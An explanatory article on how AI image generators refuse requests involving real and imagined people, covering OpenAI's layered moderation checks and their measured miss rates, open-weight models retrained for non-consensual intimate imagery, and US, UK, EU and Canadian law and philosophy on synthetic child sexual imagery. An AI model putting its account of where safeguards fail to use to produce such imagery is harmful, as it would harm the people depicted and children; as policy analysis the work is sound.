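# Refusal policies for AI images of real and imagined people

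## What a refusal policy is and which images it must sort

An image generator is software that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt, and in many products also from a photograph the user uploads. A refusal policy is the set of rules and checks that the company running the generator uses to turn down some requests. Many of its hard cases are pictures of people, because a generator can show real people doing things they never did and people who never existed.

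Pictures of real and imagined people are both synthetic depictions if software made or altered them and they show an event that no camera recorded. An imagined person corresponds to nobody who exists or has existed. An identifiable person is a real one whom others could recognise from the image or from whatever accompanies it, such as a caption. The face need not be visible. In the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a law on intimate images published without consent, the U.S. Congress counted a unique birthmark as enough to make someone recognisable.

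People make more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to a company figure cited in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). Human reviewers could check almost none of these before delivery, so software does nearly all the sorting.

### One request, from prompt to picture

OpenAI has published the steps its products follow when a user uploads a photograph of someone, such as a colleague, and asks for changes to it.

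The company checks the photograph for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual imagery of anyone under eighteen, which many statutes still call child pornography. It does this partly by perceptual hashing, which OpenAI's guide for developers, *Build with child safety in mind*, describes. Software computes a digital fingerprint of the upload and compares it with the fingerprints of known CSAM, and it can find a match even if the image has been resized or compressed. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), if a match is confirmed, the company rejects the upload, bans the account and reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. Because hashing finds only images that have already been catalogued, the company also needs a classifier, a model that scores how likely a prompt or an image is to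 break a rule. Another classifier sorts uploads by whether they show a photorealistic adult, a photorealistic child or neither. When the product launched in March 2025, OpenAI allowed no edits to photographs of children.

Then come the words. In ChatGPT the user writes to a chat model, which passes requests on to the image tool, and OpenAI has trained the chat model to decline some of them itself. This trained refusal is older than the current products; OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* already listed it among the safeguards of an earlier generator. If the chat model does pass the request on, separate classifiers examine the prompt and the photograph, and can stop the tool before it draws anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, for a model released in September 2026, adds an analysis of the two in combination. That makes sense for edits, since an ordinary photograph and an ordinary-sounding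 instruction can together amount to a request that breaks the rules. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a successor, Images 2.6.)

The next stage is generation, where the model can change a request instead of simply fulfilling or refusing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode in which the model reasons before it draws. OpenAI trained it to turn a prohibited request into a permissible one, so the user may receive a picture somewhat different from the one requested.

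Last, a model trained to reason about the content rules inspects the finished image. The user sees the image only if it passes.

The Images 2.0 card also gives some idea of how much each check contributes. OpenAI ran prompts written to provoke every sort of violation, including violence and hate, and generated 3,112 images in the ordinary mode. An automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. The check on finished images caught 598 of these, and the check on prompts caught 529, but only 60 of those were ones the image check had missed. Together they caught 658, leaving 27 that a user would have seen. In thinking mode, only 464 of 6,944 images broke the rules, but the checks missed 12.5 per cent of them, compared with 3.9 per cent in the ordinary mode. In both modes, about 99 per cent of all outputs were either harmless or blocked. Hostile prompts are rare in ordinary use, so these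 figures are a poor guide to how often a typical user sees a prohibited image.

A refusal policy works only if a company controls access to the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can then run or retrain the model on their own computer, where the developer can't enforce a policy. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites research that found tens of thousands of variants of such open-weight models, retrained to produce intimate images of people who had not consented.

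### The rule, the classifier and the threshold

Users tend to say that "the filter" blocked them. The word covers a written rule, a measurement and a decision about how to act on the measurement. These are worth separating because a policy can go wrong in any one of them while the others are fine.

The rule sits in the content specification, the written statement of which outputs a generator may and may not produce. For example, OpenAI prohibits CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated" (*Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, 2025). Software cannot apply a written rule like this directly, so a classifier estimates whether a given prompt or picture falls under it. The moderation model in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), for instance, returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each of thirteen categories. The threshold is the score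 above which the system refuses.

Google lets business customers adjust some parts of its Imagen generator's refusal system separately. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* lists three levels of blocking. The strictest blocks images with even low scores for harmful content, the default blocks medium and high scores, and the loosest blocks only high scores. The level doesn't affect what counts as harmful or how the classifier measures it. A different setting changes the rule on whom Imagen may draw: adults only, people of all ages, or nobody.

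Classifiers and rules also don't always match. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* mentions a score for health-related content that Google reports to customers but never uses to block anything. OpenAI's moderation model has a category for sexual content involving minors, but it accepts only text, so a developer who wants to enforce a rule against such content in images needs another tool.

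The distinction matters most when a refusal looks mistaken. Say a generator declines to edit a photograph of a 23-year-old woman because she looks younger. The rule, which protects children, may be sound. OpenAI acknowledges that its photorealistic-person classifier sometimes mistakes younger-looking adults for children, and it deliberately tuned the classifier to label borderline cases "child". The company accepted more false refusals (permitted images that the system blocks) to get fewer missed violations (prohibited images that it lets through). Someone who objects to this outcome is objecting to the threshold or the classifier's accuracy, and rewriting the rule would not help.

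### The grid of depictions

The rules mostly depend on whether the person is real or imagined, whether they are an adult or a minor, whether the image is sexual, whether it is realistic or obviously a drawing, and whether the person consented. These five tests give thirty-two combinations, but only twenty-two are distinct, because consent does not apply to imagined people and a child cannot consent to a sexual image. The table covers some of these twenty-two.

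| Example | Person | Age | Sexual | Style | Consent | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented family at a picnic | Imagined | Mixed | No | Realistic | Does not arise | Mostly settled: allow |
| An invented adult nude | Imagined | Adult | Yes | Realistic | Does not arise | Disputed |
| Any sexual image of an invented child | Imagined | Minor | Yes | Either | Does not arise | Disputed in law |
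| A friend's portrait in watercolour, at her request | Real | Adult | No | Drawn | Given | Settled: allow |
| A cartoon of a politician | Real | Adult | No | Drawn | None | Disputed at the edges |
| A politician at a meeting that never happened | Real | Adult | No | Realistic | None | Disputed |
| A nude portrait that an adult requests of herself | Real | Adult | Yes | Realistic | Given | Disputed |
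| A colleague's photograph altered to look undressed | Real | Adult | Yes | Realistic | None | Settled: refuse |
| A classmate's photograph altered to look undressed | Real | Minor | Yes | Realistic | Cannot be given | Settled: refuse |

The columns look more precise than the tests behind them are. Unlike a real person, an imagined one has no date of birth, only an apparent age (how old the figure looks) and perhaps a stated age (given in the prompt or caption), and the two can conflict. "Sexual" also has more than one definition. OpenAI's moderation model uses one based on purpose, covering content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" and exempting sex education, whereas the U.S. Code, in *§ 2256. Definitions for chapter*, lists particular kinds of conduct. The same section's test for realism is whether an ordinary viewer would conclude that the image shows an actual minor, and it excludes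 drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires consent to be an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud and the like, and a person who agreed to the making of an image has not necessarily agreed to its publication.

Several standard terms refer to parts of the grid. Virtual CSAM is sexual imagery of minors produced without depicting any real child. Some writers also use the term for altered photographs of real children, which obscures the distinction between real and imagined children that is central to much of the argument. A morphed image is an innocent picture of a real person altered to appear sexual. The federal definition of child pornography in the U.S. Code follows these distinctions fairly closely. It covers images whose production involved a real minor, computer images indistinguishable from such images, and images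 altered so that an identifiable minor appears in them.

Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is intimate imagery, real or synthetic, of an identifiable person who did not agree to it. When the person is a child, the image is also child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Ding and colleagues note that activists reject the popular phrase "deepfake pornography" because they say "pornography" falsely implies consent. Nudification is the use of software to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed. Specialised apps do this within minutes from a photo such as a yearbook picture, and they require no technical skill.

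### Where people agree and where they do not

There is no serious disagreement that sexual images of real children should be prohibited, whether a camera or a program produced them. Agreement on a rule does not ensure that it is enforced. Ding and colleagues open their paper with the users of X who, in December 2025, generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI. It is also close to settled that a company should refuse to make sexual images of identifiable adults without their consent.

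Policies on the other categories are less consistent. In 2025 OpenAI set out to block all erotic images, including those of invented adults, while AI companies have begun adding "spicy" and "erotica" modes to their chatbots. OpenAI also moved from blocking images of public figures to allowing images of adult public figures who have not opted out. Its head of model behaviour at the time defended that change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, arguing that AI lab employees should not decide what people may create. She made an exception for minors, where the company "decided to play it safe".

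The sharpest legal dispute is over sexual images of children who do not exist. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban to the extent that it covered pictures made without actual minors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. In December 2024, EU member state governments negotiating a new directive proposed a clause on AI-generated material for personal use. *Artificial Intelligence generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a joint paper by ECLAG, a coalition of child-protection groups, and DOT Europe, a trade association of internet companies, objected that the clause would in effect decriminalise making and possessing such material. The European Parliament and the Council reached a political agreement on the directive in June 2026, according to CDE Almería's *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de derecho penal*.

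Behind these quarrels lie two questions, one for each side of the line between imagined and real people.

The usual case against CSAM starts from the abuse of a child to produce it, but no child is abused to make an AI image that shows no real person. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) rejects the view that synthetic material therefore differs fundamentally in its harmfulness. It points to new images of survivors of past abuse, synthetic images of children who had not been abused before, and grooming and sexual extortion. These are grave harms, but most of them are to real children, and several arise because the image shows a real child. They do not settle whether to refuse a picture that resembles nobody and that its maker keeps private. A reason for refusing that picture has to come from its effects on people outside it or from something wrong in the picture itself.

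A genuine intimate photograph seems to wrong the person it shows by invading their privacy. Congress wrote this into the TAKE IT DOWN Act, where the offence for an authentic image of an adult requires that the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. For synthetic images, Congress replaced that element with lack of consent to publication, which is understandable because a fabricated body exposes nothing the person had kept hidden. Congress also required that a reasonable viewer be unable to tell the forgery from an authentic image, which suggests that the wrong lies partly in deceiving viewers. Yet Ding and colleagues count making such an image as abuse in itself, even if the maker never shows it to anyone and so neither publishes it nor deceives a viewer.

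## The law on sexual images of children who do not exist

If no child was abused to make a picture, a government needs another reason to ban it. The US Supreme Court considered four possible reasons in 2002 and rejected them all, and American law is still based on that decision. Britain, Canada and the European Union, by contrast, ban many such pictures because of what they appear to show.

In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) ruled for the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, that the government could not prosecute a man for keeping obscene AI-generated images of imagined children in his home. The American approach led to this result, but it made the judges uneasy. The opinion, which Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) reprints in full, is also a good guide to the older cases, which are easiest to follow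 in order because each depends on the reasoning of the ones before it.

### Obscenity, the home and real children

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech, including pictures and films, from government restriction, with a few exceptions such as obscenity. In Stanley v. Georgia (1969), police searching a man's house for evidence of illegal bookmaking found three reels of obscene film, and Georgia convicted him of possessing them. The Supreme Court agreed that states have broad power over obscenity, but it overturned the conviction because that power does not extend to what a person reads or watches alone at home.

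Georgia had argued that it was protecting its citizens' minds from obscenity, but the Court replied that controlling private thoughts is not a legitimate aim of government. Georgia also argued that obscene material leads to sex crimes. The Court saw little evidence of this, and added that the same reasoning would justify banning chemistry books because a reader might distil spirits at home.

The resulting right is unusual because it protects obscene material only in the home. Within four years the Court had refused to extend it to mailing, importing or transporting obscenity, even when the importer wanted the material only for private use.

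The current definition of obscenity comes from Miller v. California (1973), which set three conditions that a work must meet to be obscene. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest, roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct that the law specifically defines, and show it in a patently offensive way. And it must lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury usually decides. Local standards govern the first two conditions but not serious value, so the same picture can be obscene in one district and legal in another.

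New York v. Ferber (1982) concerned a man who had sold two sexual films of children to an undercover police officer. New York's law covered such films whether or not they were obscene. The Supreme Court upheld it and placed sexual images of real children in a category of their own, outside the First Amendment. It gave five reasons:

- Protecting children from sexual abuse is a government objective "of surpassing importance".
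- The films and photographs are a lasting record of the abuse, and circulating them adds to the harm.
- Selling them creates a financial motive to produce more.
- Their value is slight at best.
- Putting a whole class of material outside the First Amendment because of its content was consistent with the Court's earlier decisions.

Under obscenity law, courts judge the finished work and how a community would receive it. The Ferber Court rejected that test for child pornography because a film with serious artistic value can still be the product of a child's abuse. The Court also suggested that a production that needed a sexual scene involving a child character could cast an adult who looked younger, or simulate the scene. Twenty years later, this suggestion became an argument for protecting pictures made without any child.

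In Osborne v. Ohio (1990), the Supreme Court held that states may ban the possession of sexual images of real children even at home, where Stanley v. Georgia protects the possession of obscenity. Police had found four sexual photographs of adolescents in Osborne's home, and he relied on Stanley. The Court said that Georgia had been trying to improve a man's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying the market for their exploitation, and that it was reasonable to think punishing buyers would reduce production. It added that the photographs were a permanent record of the victim's abuse, and that abusers use such material to draw other children into sex.

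### The 2002 decision

By the mid-1990s Congress expected computers would soon produce convincing sexual images of children without using a real child. The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban to any sexually explicit picture that "appears to be" of a minor, whether or not a real one was involved. The ban covered production, distribution and possession, and it applied even if the picture was not obscene. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry sued, and the Supreme Court struck the provision down in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002).

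A sexual picture could lose its protection if it was obscene, under Miller, or if it was the product of child abuse, under Ferber. The 1996 act also covered pictures that were neither. The Court worried about the act's effect on serious films in which adult actors play teenagers, and mentioned *Traffic* and *American Beauty*. It read Ferber as a judgment about how the material was made. If no child was involved in the production, there was no record of abuse to circulate and no abuse for buyers to finance. The Court also rejected the claim that the material was worthless by definition, because in Ferber it had accepted that some of it might have value and had pointed to simulation as the lawful way to make it.

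The government then offered four reasons for banning virtual CSAM that did not depend on a child in the production.

- Abusers could use the pictures to groom children. The Court answered that many innocent things, such as cartoons and video games, can serve the same purpose, and that the government cannot keep material from adults because it might fall into the hands of children. It can punish the grooming.
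- The pictures could encourage people with a sexual interest in children to act on it. The Court answered that a tendency to encourage crime is not enough to justify a ban, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the pictures and any abuse.
- Virtual images sustain the market for real ones. The Court found this "somewhat implausible". If the two were interchangeable, it reasoned, the virtual images would drive out the real ones, since few producers would risk prison for abusing a child when a computer picture would do.
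- Prosecutors would struggle to prove that a picture showed a real child. The Court answered that this had the principle backwards, and that the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to get at unlawful speech.

The Court's answers rest on different grounds, which affects how well they have held up. Its answers on grooming and encouragement depend partly on evidence, and the Court said that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to abuse might change its view. Research on that connection is still inconclusive. Its answer on the market is a prediction about how criminals would behave, which nobody could test in 2002. Only its answer on proof is purely a matter of principle, and two of the justices who wrote separately doubted that it would hold for long.

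Justice Thomas agreed with the result because the government could not name one defendant who had been acquitted by claiming that his pictures were computer-generated. If technology ever blocked prosecutions, he wrote, the government might have a compelling interest in regulating some narrow category of lawful pictures. Justice O'Connor thought technology would soon reach that point. She would have read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from" and upheld the ban on virtual images that met that description.

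### Congress turns to obscenity

Congress replied in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which attacked the problem in two ways.

One was to adopt something like O'Connor's wording, which is the source of the "indistinguishable" test in the federal definition of child pornography. A defendant can escape the test by proving that no actual minor was involved in making the images. Hall and Carpenter (2026), in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, quote the Senate committee's report on the bill, which explains that this would let prosecutors make their case from the appearance of the picture. The committee also claimed that wholly virtual images were too expensive to be common and would remain so for the foreseeable future. On that assumption, it made sense to treat a realistic picture as real until the defendant showed otherwise. Cheap image generators mean the assumption no longer holds, but the defendant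 still has to prove that no actual minor was involved. The Supreme Court had already voiced doubts in 2002 about placing this kind of burden on defendants, because someone who merely possesses a picture may have no way to find out how it was made.

The other way was through obscenity law. Section 1466A of the criminal code covers "a visual depiction of any kind", including drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, if it is obscene and shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct, even if the minor does not exist. Subsection (a) sets a minimum of five years in prison for producing, distributing, receiving, or possessing with intent to distribute such a depiction. Subsection (b) punishes simple possession and has no minimum for a first offence.

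Each subsection also has a broader alternative, for pictures that appear to show a minor in certain sexual acts and lack serious value. Lack of serious value is only one of the three conditions of the Miller test. In United States v. Handley (2008), a case about a collector of Japanese comics, a federal judge in Iowa found this alternative unconstitutional because it omits the other two. Prosecutors generally rely on the version that requires obscenity.

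That version has held up well in cases against people who receive or distribute the material. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), a jury had convicted the defendant of receiving three sexual anime images of boys found on his computer. He argued that the First Amendment protected him because no real child appeared. The court disagreed because obscenity is unprotected whether the children are real or fictional, and the law struck down in 2002 had failed because it did not require obscenity. It was up to the jury to decide whether the drawings were obscene, and the court thought a reasonable jury could find that they were. The opinion is unpublished, which limits its weight as precedent, but the Fourth Circuit had reached a similar result in *United States v. Whorley* (2008).

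Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue that a crude cartoon that nobody could mistake for a photograph should not fall under the same law as a deepfake. They concede that AI has changed the situation but say their client's drawings have nothing to do with that change. Section 1466A does not draw this distinction. Obscenity depends on offensiveness and value, so a rough drawing can be obscene while a photorealistic picture with serious artistic value is not. Realism matters in American law mainly under the "indistinguishable" definition, which excludes drawings.

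In March 2026, the Solicitor General, who represents the government before the Supreme Court, told the Court that the government would not respond unless asked (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*). The justices almost never agree to hear a case without first requesting a response.

### The Anderegg ruling

In October 2023 Meta reported an Instagram account that had sent apparent AI-generated CSAM to a minor. Investigators traced it to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. According to the government, he had made hundreds of images on his own laptop with Stable Diffusion, a generator that anyone can download. Prosecutors charged him under section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images of minors, and also charged him with transferring them to a minor. They conceded that the images did not depict any real child. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the government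 appealed.

The Seventh Circuit first considered whether Stanley covered the case. The government argued that Anderegg was being punished for more than private possession, because the charge required a link to interstate commerce. His laptop had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court pointed out that the film reels in Stanley had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The commerce requirement gives Congress jurisdiction and does not describe what is wrong with the conduct. The government also argued that Stanley protected only obscenity showing adults, citing a sentence in a 2008 Supreme Court opinion that described the rule that way. The Seventh Circuit read that sentence as a summary of the difference between obscenity and real CSAM, and noted that the reasoning in Stanley was based on the films being in the home, not on their content.

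A footnote in Stanley had left open that there might be compelling reasons to override the right, and Osborne had found such reasons for images of real children. The remaining issue was whether there were equally good reasons for obscene images of children who do not exist. The government cited grooming, the normalisation of abuse, the market for real CSAM and the difficulty of proof. It had made the same arguments in Free Speech Coalition in 2002, as the court showed by setting passages from the two briefs side by side. The judges held that the Supreme Court's answers in that case bound them. They acknowledged that realistic images might be more dangerous in an abuser's hands than the cartoons and video games the Supreme Court had mentioned, but the government had brought no stronger evidence of a connection to abuse.

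This last step is open to an objection. In 2002 the Supreme Court was protecting pictures that were not obscene, and it answered the argument about proof by saying that the government may not suppress *lawful* speech to get at unlawful speech. Obscene images are not lawful speech in that sense, since the Constitution protects only keeping them at home. Arguably, a weaker reason should be enough to override so narrow a right. The government pointed out that section 1466A, unlike the 1996 act, requires obscenity. The court replied that the government was still offering the justifications the Supreme Court had rejected, which is true but doesn't fully answer the objection.

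The ruling is narrow and concerns only one man's possession, in his own home, of images that the government agrees show nobody real. The production, distribution and transfer charges, which were not part of the appeal, remain. Nor does the ruling conflict directly with the case of Seaton, who was convicted of receiving images. In practice, a person who has such an image has usually either made it or obtained it from someone else, so prosecutors can usually charge production or receipt, both of which carry the five-year minimum. Prosecutors do bring production charges. In June 2026, two months before the ruling, a federal jury in Springfield, Missouri, took about fifty minutes to convict a man of receiving child pornography and using AI to produce obscene images, according to the Justice Department (2026). That case did involve real people, however, because his AI images depicted female celebrities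 as minors.

The Seventh Circuit did not have to decide whether a person may *make* such a picture at home solely for themselves. The Supreme Court cases that narrowed Stanley all involved selling, importing or transporting the material, so a defendant could argue that Stanley protects private production as well as private possession. Prosecutors would reply that it protects possessing obscenity and has never protected making it.

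Lee also wrote a concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance if a suitable case arises. Lee recalls the predictions of Thomas and O'Connor and suggests that they may now have come true, citing testimony that AI images are using up investigators' time and a warning that abusers may disguise photographs of real children as computer-generated. Lee adds that real CSAM in the training data of image models could undermine the old answer about the market, but acknowledges that the record in the case was too thin to settle any of this. Figures from the period give mixed support to the worry about resources. *Synthetic Abuse, Real Consequences* (2026), from the National Association of Attorneys General, puts all reports to the US clearing house in 2023 at about 36.2 million, of which roughly 4,700 involved generative AI. That is about one in 7,700, though the tools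 were far weaker then than they are now.

Commentators have mostly sided with the concurrence. *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), a statement from the child-protection group PACT, calls the 2002 decision "dial-up-era jurisprudence" and urges the Supreme Court to revisit it. In *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, Lyons (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks the scale of AI-generated material at least warrants reconsideration. His colleague Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, also wants the Court to clarify the law.

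It is not clear whether the government has asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. The ordinary deadline for a petition was 23 November 2026, ninety days after the judgment, but a request for rehearing in the Seventh Circuit or an extension of time would have moved it later. Until a higher court intervenes, the ruling binds federal courts in three states, and judges elsewhere can decide whether to follow it.

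### Laws that go by appearance

Laws elsewhere mostly depend on what a picture appears to show. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, Canada's criminal code and two English statutes all cover pictures of children who do not exist, but they differ on whether the picture has to look real.

| Law | Must it look real? | Art | Private use |
|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales: pseudo-photographs | Yes, like a photograph | No specific exception | No exception |
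| England and Wales: prohibited images | No | Exempts classified films, with limits | No exception |
| EU Directive 2011/93: "realistic images" | Yes, but the term has no definition | No specific exception; the purpose must be primarily sexual | Member states may exempt some of it |
| Canada: Criminal Code | No | Defence for a legitimate artistic purpose without undue risk to minors | Exempts some material that a person creates and keeps alone |

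In 1994, long before image generators existed, Parliament extended the Protection of Children Act 1978 to pseudo-photographs, which are images, made by computer graphics or any other means, that appear to be photographs. If the predominant impression is that the person shown is a child, the law treats the person as one, even if some of the physical features are an adult's, and whether or not the child exists.

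The test is whether the object looks like a photograph, and English judges have applied it literally. In 2000 the High Court held that an item made from parts of two photographs taped together was not a pseudo-photograph, because anyone could see that it was not a photograph. The judges thought that a photocopy of the item might count as a pseudo-photograph. By that standard, most output from a current generator set to a photographic style would easily qualify, but a cartoon of the same scene would not.

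The picture must also be "indecent", which a jury decides by ordinary standards of propriety. This is a lower bar than the American obscenity standard, and serious artistic value does not automatically make a picture legal. Someone who possesses or distributes such a picture has a defence if they can prove a legitimate reason, such as genuine research. The defence does not cover making one, which carries a maximum sentence of ten years. A person in London who did only what the Seventh Circuit held to be protected, and kept the image private, would be committing a crime.

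Drawings and cartoons fall under the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, which makes it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child, including an imaginary one. Because the image need not look realistic, the act adds other requirements. The image must be pornographic, meaning that it must reasonably be assumed to have been made solely or mainly for sexual arousal. Its content must also be on a statutory list, and it must be grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise obscene. If the image belongs to a series, such as a comic, the surrounding story can help determine whether it is pornographic. The act exempts films that the official classification body has passed, unless someone has extracted a scene for sexual purposes. The maximum sentence is three years.

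EU Directive 2011/93, which tells member states what they must make criminal, defines child pornography in four parts. Two cover real children and one covers people who appear to be children. The fourth covers "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes. The directive does not define "realistic", so national courts have had to decide what it means. Sweden's Supreme Court did so in 2012 in the case of a translator of Japanese comics who had 39 drawings on his computer. It found only one of them realistic, and acquitted him on that one as well, partly because his profession made the possession defensible. In Germany, distributing even obviously fictional material is a crime, but possessing material is a crime only if it shows an actual or a realistic event.

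The directive also lets member states exempt realistic images that a person produces and keeps solely for private use, under two conditions. The producer must not have used material covered by the other parts of the definition, such as images of real children, and there must be no risk of dissemination. Lawmakers in 2011 probably pictured someone using a pencil or a graphics program. With an image generator, the first condition is very hard to check because users seldom know what images the model was trained on.

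The clause on AI images for personal use that governments proposed in December 2024 clearly derives from this option. ECLAG and DOT Europe objected that the clause would in effect decriminalise AI-generated material, and their objection therefore applies in part to a choice that member states already had. National rules built on the 2011 text still decide cases, because a political agreement like the one reached in June 2026 must be formally adopted and then written into each country's law.

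Canada's Criminal Code covers any visual representation of a person who is "depicted as being" under eighteen and engaged in explicit sexual activity. In the leading case, R v Sharpe (2001), the Supreme Court of Canada restored the ban on possession, which lower courts had struck down as a violation of free expression. The Court held that a "person" can be imaginary, so drawings count, and that a figure counts as under eighteen if a reasonable observer would take it to be.

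In Sharpe, the Canadian court faced much the same arguments as the American court did a year later, including grooming and the encouragement of offenders, but it let the government win on weaker evidence. The government did not have to prove scientifically that possession causes abuse, and a "reasoned apprehension of harm" was enough. The American court wanted a direct connection. Much of the disagreement between the two countries is about who should bear the risk while the evidence is uncertain.

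The majority nevertheless thought the ban covered some material it should not, and read two exceptions into it. One protects written or visual works that a person creates alone and keeps solely for their own use. The judges thought such works pose little risk to children, and that banning them comes close to punishing thought. The other protects certain private recordings of lawful sexual activity. The court also read the defence of artistic merit generously, so that any objectively established artistic value was enough. Parliament narrowed that defence in 2005. A defendant now needs a legitimate purpose related to art, education, science, medicine or the administration of justice, and the material must not pose an undue risk of harm to people under eighteen.

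The exception for solitary work may not cover someone who uses an image generator alone. If the generator runs on a company's servers, the user has arguably not created the picture alone, and if the company stores a copy, the user is not the only one keeping it.

### Why the right to possess is not a right to be supplied

Even if the Supreme Court leaves Anderegg in place and every American can legally keep obscene virtual CSAM at home, a company that runs an image generator would have no duty to make any, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies. Even against the government, the Supreme Court has held that the right to possess obscenity at home does not include a right to buy or receive it. In United States v. Reidel (1971), it let the government prosecute a man for mailing obscene material to adults who wanted it, although they could lawfully have read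 it at home.

A company that hosts an image generator is in Reidel's position. Its computers make the picture and send it to the user, which looks much more like producing and distributing than possessing. A data centre is also not a home, so the protection for possessing obscene material at home would not apply. Producing and distributing are both crimes under section 1466A if the picture is obscene and the company acts knowingly. How much a company "knows" about one output among billions is uncertain, but a company that had decided to permit such pictures could hardly claim ignorance of them. Section 230, which shields internet companies from much liability for what users post, has no effect on federal criminal law.

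Some sexual pictures of imagined minors are not obscene, and in principle the 2002 decision protects making and distributing those as well. A company would be rash to rely on this. For each picture, it would have to predict what a jury in an unknown district would find offensive and whether the picture had serious value. If the picture were realistic enough to fall under the "indistinguishable" definition, the company might also have to prove that no actual minor was involved in making it, which could be difficult if its model was trained on a huge number of images that nobody has fully examined. The protection does not apply outside the United States, so a company that wanted to allow these pictures would need a separate policy for American users, and even there it could not be sure how each prosecution would end.

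## Can an image with no victim be wrong?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to other people. The adult's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. Philosophers call this the harm principle. Applied to a sexual image of an imagined child that its maker shows to nobody, it seems to support a short argument:

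1. An act is wrong only if it harms someone other than the person who does it.
2. Making this image and keeping it private harms nobody else.
3. So making it and keeping it private is not wrong.

The harm principle does not contain premise 1, because it concerns coercion. Mill tended to describe purely private faults as foolish or degrading rather than strictly immoral, but people can accept his limit on coercion without sharing that view. They can think that making the image is wrong and that the police should leave the maker alone.

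Premise 2 depends partly on whether such images lead some people to abuse real children, and partly on how the generator was made. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* points out that developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on data that included some CSAM, so a picture that resembles nobody may still depend partly on the abuse of real children. The philosophical question is whether anything would be wrong with a picture if its generator had been trained without CSAM and the picture had no further effects.

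An act can be wrong without harming anyone. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) discusses the standard example, a sexual assault on an unconscious person who never learns of it and suffers no injury or trauma. Almost everyone thinks this is gravely wrong, presumably because it violates the person's rights. Benn (2025) argues similarly in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent* that making a sexual image of a real person without their consent wrongs them, whatever happens next. Neither explanation works for images of an imagined child, who has no rights to violate and whose consent nobody could seek.

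When the person in an image is imagined, the only arguments available against it are those that do not depend on that person. Benn lists several from the older debate about pornography: that it corrupts the viewer, encourages violence, or subordinates women as a group. She considers them incomplete because they cannot explain how a deepfake wrongs the person it shows.

### The gamer's dilemma

Philosophers have tested these arguments mostly on video games. Luck (2009), in *The gamer's dilemma*, observed that players commit murder in games all the time and hardly anyone minds. Nobody dies, so a virtual murder looks no worse than taking a pawn in chess. But no child suffers in a game that simulates child abuse either, and most people find the idea of such a game repugnant. Ali (2015), in *A New Solution to the Gamer's Dilemma*, sets the puzzle out in steps:

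1. Players believe that virtual murder is permissible and virtual child abuse is not.
2. Virtual murder is permissible because it directly harms nobody.
3. Virtual child abuse directly harms nobody either.
4. No other moral difference separates the two.
5. So players must give up one of their beliefs.

The same puzzle applies to pictures. A crime novelist can ask an image generator for an invented corpse without anyone thinking it wrong.

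Most philosophers who respond to Luck dispute step 4 and look for the missing difference. Christopher Bartel proposed that a player who commits virtual child abuse does something real, because virtual child abuse is itself child pornography, while a player who commits virtual murder only pretends. Patridge (2013), in *Pornography, Ethics, and Video Games*, doubts the classification. Bartel borrows a definition under which material is pornography only if most of its intended audience can reasonably be expected to use it for sexual gratification, and people might play a deliberately shocking game for other reasons.

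A more basic problem is that the label does not explain why virtual material would be wrong, because making it does not involve the abuse that goes into making real material. Bartel therefore needed a separate reason to think virtual material wrong, and he took one from Neil Levy.

### Inequality and harm to a group

Levy (2002) wrote *Virtual child pornography* in response to the Supreme Court's decision of that year. He found the evidence that virtual material harms children inconclusive at best, but argued that it harms women. In his view, sexual imagery of children, real or virtual, necessarily presents inequality as erotic, which helps to keep women subordinate in a sexist society even if no child is harmed.

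Patridge explains how this would work. Women are oppressed partly through images that present them as existing for men's sexual enjoyment, and partly by being treated as less than fully adult. Material that makes the gap between adult and child arousing reinforces both. She thinks Levy may well be right about this but gives the wrong kind of reason for objecting to such material. People who recoil from a simulation of child abuse are reacting to what it depicts being done to a child, and an explanation in which children matter only because of an effect on women overlooks that.

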